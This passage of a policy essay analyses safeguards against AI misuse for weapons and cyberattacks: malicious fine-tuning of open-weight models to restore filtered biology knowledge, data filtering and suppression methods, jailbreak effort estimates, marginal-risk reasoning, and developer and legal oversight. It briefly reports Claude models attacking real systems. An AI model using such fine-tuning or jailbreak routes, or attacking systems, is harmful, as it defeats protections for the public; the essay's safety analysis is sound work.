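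This was a much better test than counting how often the released model refuses. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, because their training data was limited and their software tools were simple. They also did not restore the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The comparison with other open models, however, probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, because those models got no malicious training.

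The test's results also have to stay valid for longer than those for a hosted model, because anyone who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 can apply the training methods of 2027 to it. A worst-case test doesn't protect anyone by itself, since the developer of a model that fails still has to withhold the weights or find a safeguard that survives fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

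### Removing knowledge before training

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is the main candidate for a safeguard that survives fine-tuning. Removing only some of it doesn't seem to work. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that had no such reduction.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried a more thorough version, training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on filtered data. A keyword search picked out documents with at least two suspicious terms, about 8% of the main training set. The strictest filter removed all of these, while a milder one used a small classifier to review some of them first. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no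 loss of unrelated abilities.

They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of papers related to biological threats. The filtered models still did much worse on questions about such threats than a model trained on unfiltered data. They withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, while earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, had typically failed within several hundred.

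This is impressive, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per processor-hour. The attacker that Wallace and colleagues had in mind could spend at least 10,000 times as much. A larger model would cost more to fine-tune, but the experiment doesn't show that filtering would stop a well-funded attacker.

Filtering also fails if the attacker supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models could use it to answer. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped, but no combination of defences survived an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. The researchers point out that if someone can find the passage with a search engine, the model may not add much. That seems right for single facts, but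 less so for a project that combines information from hundreds of papers.

### Training a model to be bad at a subject

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combine filtering with deliberate suppression. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. An ordinary training step changes the model's parameters θ to reduce its prediction error L on permitted text. After every 50 such steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical text. Leaving out the details of the optimiser, the two steps are

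θ ← θ − η∇L(permitted text)

θ ← θ + cη∇L(medical text),

where η is the size of an ordinary step and c is the relative strength of the suppression, usually 5. The second step makes the model worse at predicting medical text.

The researchers then counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker would need to fine-tune the model on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

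| Model size (parameters) | Filtering documents | Filtering individual tokens | Filtering, then unlearning after training | Filtering plus suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
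| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

For the largest model, the attack took about 20 times as long against suppression as against document filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. That would matter if the trend continued for much larger models. But the attack still needs only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of what the model saw in its original training.

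These numbers seem to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models withstood 305 million tokens, probably in part because the two papers measure different things. A model can learn to predict the wording of medical papers long before it knows enough medicine to answer hard questions. Glarou and Jaggi found that the suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one on medical questions when the attack ended. The ability to answer questions matters more for weapons, so the table may understate how hard it is to restore the abilities an attacker needs.

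Suppression also did some damage to the model's knowledge of biology, the subject closest to the suppressed material that the researchers wanted to keep. If real weapons knowledge were suppressed, that damage would affect the biologists who already lose most from broad classifiers.

Specialised biological models raise similar questions. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viral genomes from its training data, and other researchers later improved some of its dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on viral genomes. As *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out, nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without the filtering, so we can't tell how much of the lost ability the fine-tuning restored.

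Outsiders also know little about how commercial developers filter training data. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful data, but none had said precisely what they removed or how well it worked. Anthropic later wrote that removing some data had "somewhat hampered" Claude Opus 4.6 in biology, and that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly undo the effect by fine-tuning.

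Data removal looks less promising against cyberattacks. The weaknesses that held gpt-oss back were in general skills, such as using tools and persisting with a good approach. A developer can't remove those skills without making the model worse at ordinary programming.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also host a model first and publish its weights after seeing how people misuse it. Each stage before publication is reversible. The delay is most useful if the developer decides in advance what evidence would make it keep the weights private, since commercial pressure to publish will probably grow.

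A developer could also give the public a filtered model and trusted users a fully capable one, as Rathi and Radford (2026) suggest in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. It could make the second model by training the filtered one further on the dual-use material that was removed. Rathi and Radford describe this as reasonably efficient for a developer but still quite expensive for an attacker. If the fully capable model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can also put a classifier in front of it.

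Other researchers try to confine dangerous knowledge to a small set of parameters during training. The developer can then delete those parameters from the public version and keep them in the trusted one, so a single training run produces both versions.

O'Brien and colleagues propose a simpler approach for hosted models, in which the developer could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use knowledge only when a trusted user is asking. It relies on the main weakness of filtering, which is that a filtered model can still use information in its prompt. This approach wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because its users can connect it to any database they like.

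*ABC-Bench* suggests restricting help with evading DNA-synthesis screening for everyone, while offering tiered access to help with designing DNA fragments and operating laboratory robots. This seems sensible, but the safety of the public version depends on the filtering behind it. If an attacker can easily restore the missing ability, the tiers mostly affect honest users.

### Does withholding help achieve anything?

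The marginal-risk argument says that a developer gains little by refusing help that people can get elsewhere. In the earlier formula for the harm a model adds, p₁ is an attacker's chance of success with the model and p₀ the chance without it. If the attacker could use a free unguarded model instead and succeed with probability p₂, even a perfect classifier prevents only about

N × (p₁ − p₂) × H.

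Suppose attempts succeed 1 time in 1,000 without AI, 3 times with the best free model and 4 times with the leading model if no classifier blocks its use. Compared with no AI, the leading model adds 3 successes per 1,000 attempts. But a classifier on it prevents only 1 of them, because attackers will use the free model instead. If the free model is just as good, the classifier prevents none.

Some users do switch to a competitor's model, as the chikungunya platform did for requests that Claude would refuse. But the avian influenza researcher fell back on weaker Claude models, apparently because they were convenient or good enough. An attacker may also not know which free model is best, or may lack the hardware to run it. The calculation above therefore probably understates what a classifier prevents.

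The size of p₁ − p₂ depends on how far open-weight models trail the leading models. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they were about four months behind. In July, AISI estimated four to seven months on cyber tasks. A year earlier, O'Brien and colleagues had cited estimates of six to twelve months, so the gap may be shrinking, although the estimates use different measures.

Neither of the 2026 figures measures biological uplift. The gpt-oss tests offer a rough comparison, since the maliciously trained model matched o3 on SecureBio's tests about four months after OpenAI released o3. But it trailed o3 on most of OpenAI's own biology tests, and none of these tests measures whether a novice could make a weapon. Free models could be further behind in biology than in general ability, or they could match the leading models in the abilities that matter to an attacker.

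### What a few months are worth

If the lag is four months, a classifier on the leading model delays access to each new level of ability but doesn't prevent it. The delay can still be worth a lot. In its August Risk Report, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic estimated that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damages. If unguarded access to a new model would add a risk of that size, a four-month delay would avoid about a third of a year's expected damages, or at least tens of billions of dollars.

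The delay reduces the later risk only if defenders use the time. They probably can in cybersecurity, where Glasswing partners are already using restricted models to find software flaws before attackers do. Four months is much less useful for developing vaccines or improving the screening of DNA orders.

A lag of months can also hide large jumps in ability, such as the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy network. An attacker who needed to break into a network like that would have gained nothing from a free model at Sol's level. In biology, Mowshowitz similarly worries about a tenfold acceleration, or about models that let people do what they previously could not. He isn't very worried about a modest speed-up, such as the 1.42 times that Anthropic cites from a study of 2025 models.

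The marginal-risk argument is therefore strongest where free models can already do everything an attacker needs, and weakest for an ability that has just appeared in the leading model. This is a reason to put a classifier on the leading model even if the same developer leaves its older models unguarded.

### If every developer reasons this way

Suppose two companies host equally capable models without classifiers. Each can truthfully say that adding one would achieve nothing, because attackers would use the other company's model. But if both added classifiers, attackers would lose access to both models. Each company's marginal risk is therefore zero even though the two together may pose a serious risk.

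The same reasoning can let risk build up over time. If each new open-weight release raises attackers' chance of success by 5% compared with the best model already available, no single release looks important, but the chance doubles after 15 releases. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers of open-weight models also consider absolute risk. OpenAI's two questions covered absolute risk, since a model that reached High would have failed the first even if other open models were just as dangerous.

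The two hosting companies could still agree to add classifiers. Developers can't add them to weights they have already published, so each release permanently raises the minimum level of help available to attackers.

Leading developers also influence how quickly unguarded models catch up. Mowshowitz's commentary on the August Risk Report describes Anthropic's concern that distillation, or training a model on Claude's answers, might pass on Claude's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic's research also spreads to competitors, and its commercial success encourages investment in rival models, so the existence of free alternatives depends partly on what Anthropic does. Theft of its weights could eliminate the lag, though in February Anthropic considered it unlikely that a thief could make a stolen model widely available before the company noticed and had it shut down.

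### How Anthropic reports both kinds of risk

Anthropic's Risk Reports rate marginal risk, which they define as the risk the company's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. They also rate absolute risk, the industry-wide risk if all AI developers had models and practices similar to Anthropic's.

In February, Anthropic's rating for marginal risk matched its rating for absolute risk, both for known chemical and biological weapons and for novel ones. The labels are broad enough, though, that one risk could be several times as large as the other.

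The absolute measure matters most for the models that Anthropic serves without classifiers. Anthropic could have defended serving Sonnet 4 this way by pointing to similar free models, but it argued instead that the model is too weak to add much risk. If Anthropic is right about what such models can do, that argument would hold even if every developer served a similar model without classifiers.

However, absolute risk in this sense assumes that every developer is as careful as Anthropic, so it is not the total risk the world faces. If some developers publish the weights of equally capable models or run weaker safeguards, the total risk is higher, and neither of Anthropic's ratings includes the difference. Both ratings could be "very low" even when the overall danger is considerable.

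The August report, which The Next Web says covers the period to July 15, also gives both marginal and absolute risk. During the eleven-month gap on the contractor platforms, a contractor who wanted help with a weapon could have downloaded an open-weight model instead, so the gap's marginal effect was limited to whatever Claude could do better. The absolute risk looks quite different, because judging it means imagining that every leading developer accidentally gave tens of thousands of contractors unguarded access for most of a year.

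## How do developers and outside reviewers check these decisions?

Anthropic rates its own risks, and the executives who approve the ratings also decide what the company may release. Its board usually sees the assessment only after that decision. Some outsiders may comment on a draft, but the public sees a later version, which may be redacted.

### One decision under Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, calls for a biological-weapons classifier on a new small model only if the model reaches CB-1, the threshold for known weapons. For models that reach it, the company plans to apply protections that include classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers".

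Anthropic's experts gather the evidence and draft a Risk Report, which covers all the company's public models and some internal ones. Colleagues look for gaps and weak methods, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. The officer also reviews major contracts, presumably including any that grant a large customer an exemption.

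Once the two executives have approved the report, it goes to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. Both bodies have to approve it only if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The executives could therefore decide alone if Anthropic argued that the small model was too weak to matter. The board and the trust would also have to agree if it argued that the model was dangerous but that attackers could get the same help elsewhere. The stricter rule seems right for the second argument, because any developer with capable competitors can make it.

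Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Releasing a small model wouldn't trigger this requirement, nor would removing the classifier from an existing model. Anthropic must also report noteworthy changes to its safeguards, generally in the next Risk Report. But a report can leave out the 30 days before its publication, so a change made early in that period could go unreported for about seven months. The company has announced some changes much sooner, including Fable 5's narrower classifier.

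The rule for internal models requires a separate analysis within 30 days if a new model greatly increases the risk from misalignment or automated research, but it leaves a gap because a similar increase in the risk from weapons doesn't require one. Anthropic has begun to review models before staff use them widely. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that seems stronger than Mythos. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic reviewed this model mostly through discussions among key staff, in a much shorter process than the one before a public release, and then deployed it first in a few places with better controls.

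Employees are another check. At least 200 of them must receive the unredacted Risk Report. Other staff with regular clearance get a version with few redactions, though until July 2026 they too were entitled to the full text. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures. The review could find a missing approval, but it isn't meant to judge whether a model was too weak to need a classifier.

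### From required safeguards to a "strong argument"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. To keep a model under ASL-2, staff had to make an affirmative case that it was far enough below the relevant threshold.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, keeps the AI Safety Level (ASL) labels for protections that already exist. Anthropic found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for more capable models, so it now says a developer should make a "strong argument" that its models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. The company had already moved in this direction in 2024, when it rewrote the ASL-3 requirements to focus on results instead of particular measures.

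The larger change is that the strong argument is now a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone. It reasons that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still commits to delaying development in some cases, for example if it has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model and can't yet make the argument. But "highly capable" here means able to automate AI research, so a model dangerous only in biology would not trigger this commitment.

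An outsider can check a fixed requirement fairly easily by asking whether the classifier is running. Checking whether an argument is strong is harder, especially if the developer decides what counts as strong. But a developer can meet every fixed requirement and still miss a danger that the requirements don't cover. A good argument has to cover every way people can access the model, and Anthropic's February argument did not adequately cover access by its contractors.

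### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 separates advice from decisions. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews evidence about a model's abilities and safeguards, then recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees the process. This separation could show when executives overrule their experts, but outsiders can see this only if OpenAI publishes the advice.

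The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to acknowledge such a change publicly and to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic faces the same temptation to relax its requirements, so its policy requires the board and the Trust to approve such a change.

Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case before the general release of a model that reaches a critical capability level for misuse. Staff develop safeguards and write the case, and an internal governance body must find it adequate before the release. None of the three developers lets an outsider veto a release.

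### A safety case for leaving the classifier off

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) builds one for a hypothetical AI assistant. Testers estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer enters this estimate into a quantitative model of how many would-be attackers that effort would discourage, then calculates the remaining risk. The developer repeats the calculation after release, so that a newly discovered jailbreak raises the estimated risk and prompts a response.

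We can add their main idea to the earlier formula for the harm a model causes. If S(t) is the share of attackers willing to spend time t on getting past the safeguards, the added harm is roughly

N × S(t) × (p₁ − p₀) × H.

AISI's expert needed 10 minutes to break one system's biological safeguards and about seven hours to break another's. If 80% of attackers would spend 10 minutes but only 5% would spend seven hours, the stronger safeguards would reduce the added harm by a factor of 16. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because attackers who persist are also likely to be better at building weapons.

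Without a classifier, S(t) is close to 1, so the case depends on p₁ − p₀ being very small. Anthropic made this kind of case when it kept Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. It claimed, in effect, that serving Sonnet 4 without a biological classifier does not make novices significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with a known weapon, even if they get past the model's refusal training.

| Part of the case | Evidence | Assumption | Observation that would reverse it |
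|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 gives novices limited help with planning | Uplift of 1.70 times in the planning trial, against a threshold of 2.8 | The early version in the trial was about as capable as the released one | A larger trial of the released version finds uplift above 2.8 times |
| Better plans rarely lead to a finished weapon | In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 5.2% of people with AI models completed the core laboratory tasks, against 6.6% without | Attackers would use the models about as well as the participants did | Trained users complete the core tasks much more often with Sonnet 4 than without it |
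| The model does not become more dangerous after release | Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635 on virology tasks, below the 0.8 threshold | New software tools and further training add little | Sonnet 4 scores above 0.8 with newer tools |
| Real attackers get little from it | Anthropic judged that its weakest models gave an avian influenza researcher mainly clerical help | Anthropic notices a fair share of serious misuse | A novice completes a difficult step of a weapons project with Sonnet 4's help |

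A larger planning trial would be the easiest way to strengthen this case. With about nine people per group, the uncertainty range for Sonnet 4's uplift was about 1.1 to 2.5 times on the more favourable reading of Anthropic's figures. With 30 people per group and the same average scores, the range would narrow to about 1.4 to 2.1 times, well below the threshold.

The avian influenza researcher was a professional, so that episode can't refute a claim about novices, but it shows how much the claim leaves out. The risk of an expert trying to create a new pathogen needs a separate safety case, with different evidence.

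If a developer wrote down in advance which observations would reverse its decision, it would find them harder to explain away later, and reviewers would benefit too. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post about the August Risk Report, notes that Anthropic formalised its argument about misalignment more fully than its argument about weapons. A reviewer of the weapons section may therefore have to reconstruct some of the argument before testing it.

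### METR's verdict on one section

Anthropic tried out external review when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a practice report on the risk of misaligned models. An internal team and METR each reviewed it. METR then reviewed one section of the February 2026 Risk Report and published its findings in May.

That section concerned automated research. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in some field. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse and its questions were badly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", and it had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it completely.

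METR said that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating based on the report alone. It accepted the rating because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a field. A rating can be right even if the published reasons for it are inadequate. But some of the later evidence came from months of public use, so a reviewer deciding before the release would not have had it.

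In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR explains that Anthropic also gave it access to unpublished material. Without that access, an ordinary reader probably could not have spotted the miscounted answer. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response to its criticism, so the review seems to have improved the report.

### Who has reviewed the biology?

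METR's review did not cover the two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and there seems to be no comparable published review of them. The outside assessment of Mythos 5.1 comes closest, but it is about a later model and uses only public evidence.

An independent reviewer might have questioned the February rating for known weapons, which Anthropic has since raised. But a reviewer who read only the report would probably have missed the unguarded contractor platforms, because they weren't in it.

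The August report offers more for a biologist to check. For novel weapons, Mowshowitz reports three estimates by Anthropic:

- a 1–10% chance that a given threat actor attempts to develop such a weapon
- a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds
- a 5–20% chance per decade that someone uses the finished weapon or releases it by accident.

Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. About ten such actors would produce the overall range Mowshowitz quotes, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade.

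The top of this range is 400 times the bottom, so the answer depends largely on the choice of inputs. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low. He points out that Anthropic itself considers it likely that the first step is already happening, and that there have been accidental releases. If the chance of an attempt were 50% for each of the ten actors, the top of the range would be about 1 in 10 per decade. A reviewer with experience of state weapons programmes could help a great deal with these estimates, even without access to the model.

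Anthropic's policy requires external review only if the Trust requests it, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. If the Trust made no request, a model could therefore cross CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, without Anthropic having to get the biological section reviewed externally.

### The Trust's unused power

The Long-Term Benefit Trust could close this gap. Since April 2026, it has been able to request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report. It must also approve the reviewers, and Anthropic has to brief it regularly. But The Next Web and Mowshowitz both point out that it had not requested a review of the August report. Mowshowitz says he would at least request one for the next report.

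The trustees have considerable power in principle. They can appoint and remove some of Anthropic's directors and will eventually control a majority of the board, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic says the trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust had four members when Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July. Four people can't check every classifier and exemption, and much of what they know comes from Anthropic's briefings.

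There may have been a good reason not to request a review in August, since the trustees receive the underlying report and may have found it convincing. But Anthropic had just raised its February rating for weapons and warned that there might be similar gaps it didn't know about. Short of a catastrophe, it is hard to think of a stronger reason for an outside review of the biological section.

### What redactions hide

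Anthropic allows redactions to comply with the law, protect trade secrets and people's privacy, and keep dangerous information from the public. Since July, its policy has required it to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason.

Some secrecy about classifiers is clearly justified, because a list of the dangerous questions a classifier misses would help attackers. But outsiders need the same information to judge whether the classifier works. An external reviewer can resolve this conflict by reading the list privately and publishing a verdict. Under Anthropic's rules, reviewers see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days and to assess whether its redactions were reasonable. It asked METR to do the same for the *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025).

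For the August report, Anthropic also tried a quicker kind of review. It gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it check whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. This took 24 minutes. The Next Web reports that the review described the section it covered as largely faithful, but part of it as "more reassuring than the full record supports". According to the review, Anthropic had also completely redacted an incident that was unusually informative about the models' alignment, when it could have published a version without the sensitive details. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not restore the incident.

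This kind of review can find contradictions in more documents than a person could read in the same time. It can't replace an independent reviewer, because Anthropic trained Mythos 5, chose what it could see and decided what to do with its objections. Its review begins with a note about this conflict of interest.

### Embedded evaluators

Even an unredacted report contains only what the developer knows. In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match this. Such an evaluator could test whether a classifier is running on a particular platform instead of relying on the developer's account.

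Anthropic has some experience with similar arrangements. Mowshowitz reports that a METR staff member looked for weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its own AI use and found several new ones, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. METR is also spending eight weeks investigating the four incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) says Anthropic has left open the possibility of further work.

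The eight weeks began in early September, so the investigation should run until about early November. It is narrower than the promise because it covers past cyber incidents, not current decisions about who gets a classifier. As of early October, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published findings from an evaluator with a standing right to inspect those decisions.

The Blaze, a conservative outlet, also questions METR's independence. METR grew out of an organisation led by Paul Christiano, a former housemate and colleague of Amodei, and several of its staff have links to effective altruism, a movement with ties to people at Anthropic. The rules for reviewing Risk Reports exclude anyone with a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with someone there. Christiano's past connection with Amodei doesn't obviously break these rules, and METR's criticism of the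 February report is good evidence that it is willing to disagree with the company in public.

Reviewers from the same intellectual community as Anthropic may share its assumptions, such as how much help a novice needs. For reviews of classifiers, it would make sense to add biosecurity specialists and software auditors. The specialists could question the threat model, and the auditors could look for traffic that the classifiers never see.

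### Do thresholds move as models approach them?

Critics accuse developers of loosening their rules just before the rules would become inconvenient. Anthropic's own record of changes provides several examples:

- On May 14, 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Previously, it had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state.
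- In February 2026, it dropped its general commitment to meet its safety standards regardless of what competitors did.
- In May 2026, it reworded CB-2 about two weeks before it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- In July 2026, it clarified that a model would not cross the threshold for automated research merely by making AI progress much faster than it would otherwise be. Overall progress would also have to accelerate dramatically.

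Anthropic revised version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy four times between February and July 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that "the central principle is trust" because the company can change the policy at any time. He also says the move to version 3 broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions.

Anthropic replies in part that it now understands the threats better than when it wrote the rules. On insiders, it argued that the danger from known weapons depends on many people getting unguarded access, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than theft by a few employees. The person who led Anthropic's rewrite of the rules also said that some old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei more recently answered critics by listing decisions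 that had hurt the company, including its aggressive biological filtering and the delay to Mythos.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI, argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. But GovAI worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and it notes that Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

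The timing of the changes is weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks. A company learns most about a threshold when a model gets close to it, so even an honest developer would make many of its revisions then. Not every change has loosened the rules, either. The April revision gave the Trust its power to request reviews. Anthropic has also sometimes been more cautious than its rules required, such as when it blocked almost all biology on Fable 5.

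However, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both apply the thresholds and propose changes to them. The board must approve any change after consulting the Trust, but no outsider has to agree that the new wording is better. One remedy would be to apply a looser threshold only to models whose training begins after the change. Anthropic could still correct a badly written rule, but under this remedy it would have had to judge Mythos 5 by the old wording, "significantly help".

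## What do laws require of these decisions?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models. These laws require developers to assess severe risks, explain how they manage them, and report certain incidents, but none requires a real-time blocking classifier.

### The EU treats filtering as an option

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. The Code is voluntary, and developers can show that they comply in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

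A developer that signs the Code must use "appropriate" safety measures that are robust enough to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks. The Code lists input and output filtering as only one example, alongside refusal training, cleaner training data and staged access for vetted users.

Signatories may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and they must always consider CBRN weapons and large-scale cyberattacks. For a weak model, they could meet this requirement by arguing that its capabilities are limited. For a model that could help a novice build a weapon, refusal training alone seems unlikely to be robust enough, because people can easily find jailbreaks online.

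Before release, the developer must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. Among other things, the report has to describe:

- all the safety measures, how they meet the Code's standard, and their limitations
- the versions of the model on the market or in use, and how their safeguards differ
- the risk with the safeguards in place, compared with the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities
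- why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail.

The last item is close to what a good safety case would contain. A developer that serves a model without a classifier on the grounds that the model is weak would have to tell the AI Office what evidence would undermine that argument.

### Changing a safeguard after release

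Under the Code, the developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds in some material way. Switching off a classifier doesn't automatically meet that condition, but removing a biology classifier almost certainly would if the case relied on it. It is less clear whether narrowing one would. Anthropic could argue that Fable 5's narrower classifier still catches the dangerous requests, while a regulator might first want to know how many it misses.

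If a deliberate change to the model triggers an update to the model's report, the developer must finish the update before it releases the change. Under the Code's glossary, versions with different safeguards are versions of the same model, so removing a classifier is probably a change to the model, but the text is unclear on this. After an accidental failure, the developer only has to finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time". A company's most capable models also need an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

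The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since August 2, 2026. It can request information, get access to models and recall them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. With access, it could test a classifier directly by sending requests.

### Three similar state laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first. New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten by *S. 8828*, and Illinois's SB 315 reuse most of its definitions. The laws cover "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

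The table compares the main duties. Its start dates come from the law firms Goodwin (*California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025), Davis Polk (on New York), and Davis Wright Tremaine (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, except where a later date appears below |
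| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes, in more detail | Yes, from January 1, 2028 |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Report one that puts people in imminent danger | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Same, if the state agrees to the schedule | Regularly |
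| Hire an independent auditor | No | No | Every year, from January 1, 2028 |

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards and reviews them before deployment. The framework doesn't have to promise a classifier, but large developers must comply with their own frameworks, so leaving off a promised classifier could break the law. This makes voluntary commitments more meaningful, but it also gives developers a reason to keep them vague, because a court could enforce a promise to run a classifier on all public traffic much more easily than a promise to make a "strong argument".

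Developers can also change their frameworks, so a company could still loosen a threshold shortly before releasing a model, as critics accuse Anthropic of doing. Developers must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of a material change.

California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. The total could be much higher if a long failure counted as many violations, but the law doesn't define how to count them. New York's maximum rises to $3 million after the first violation.

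### Which dangers count?

The state laws cover catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

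Biological misuse fits this definition well, but cyber misuse fits it less well because a person who directs a model step by step through an attack provides human oversight. A developer that leaves a cyber classifier off may therefore have few duties under these laws regarding such attackers, even if they could do enormous damage.

The definition also excludes information that people can get in substantially similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore use this exclusion if a dangerous fact is already in a textbook, but not if the fact is otherwise available only from a competitor's open-weight model. This makes the marginal-risk argument less effective here than in company policies.

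### Audits and the White House accord

Illinois went further than the other states by requiring annual independent audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Developers will have to publish redacted audit reports, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*.

If a developer promises in its framework to run classifiers on all traffic, these audits could reveal the kind of gap that Anthropic missed on its contractor platforms. But the audits assess compliance with the framework, so an auditor might have nothing to object to if the developer promises very little.

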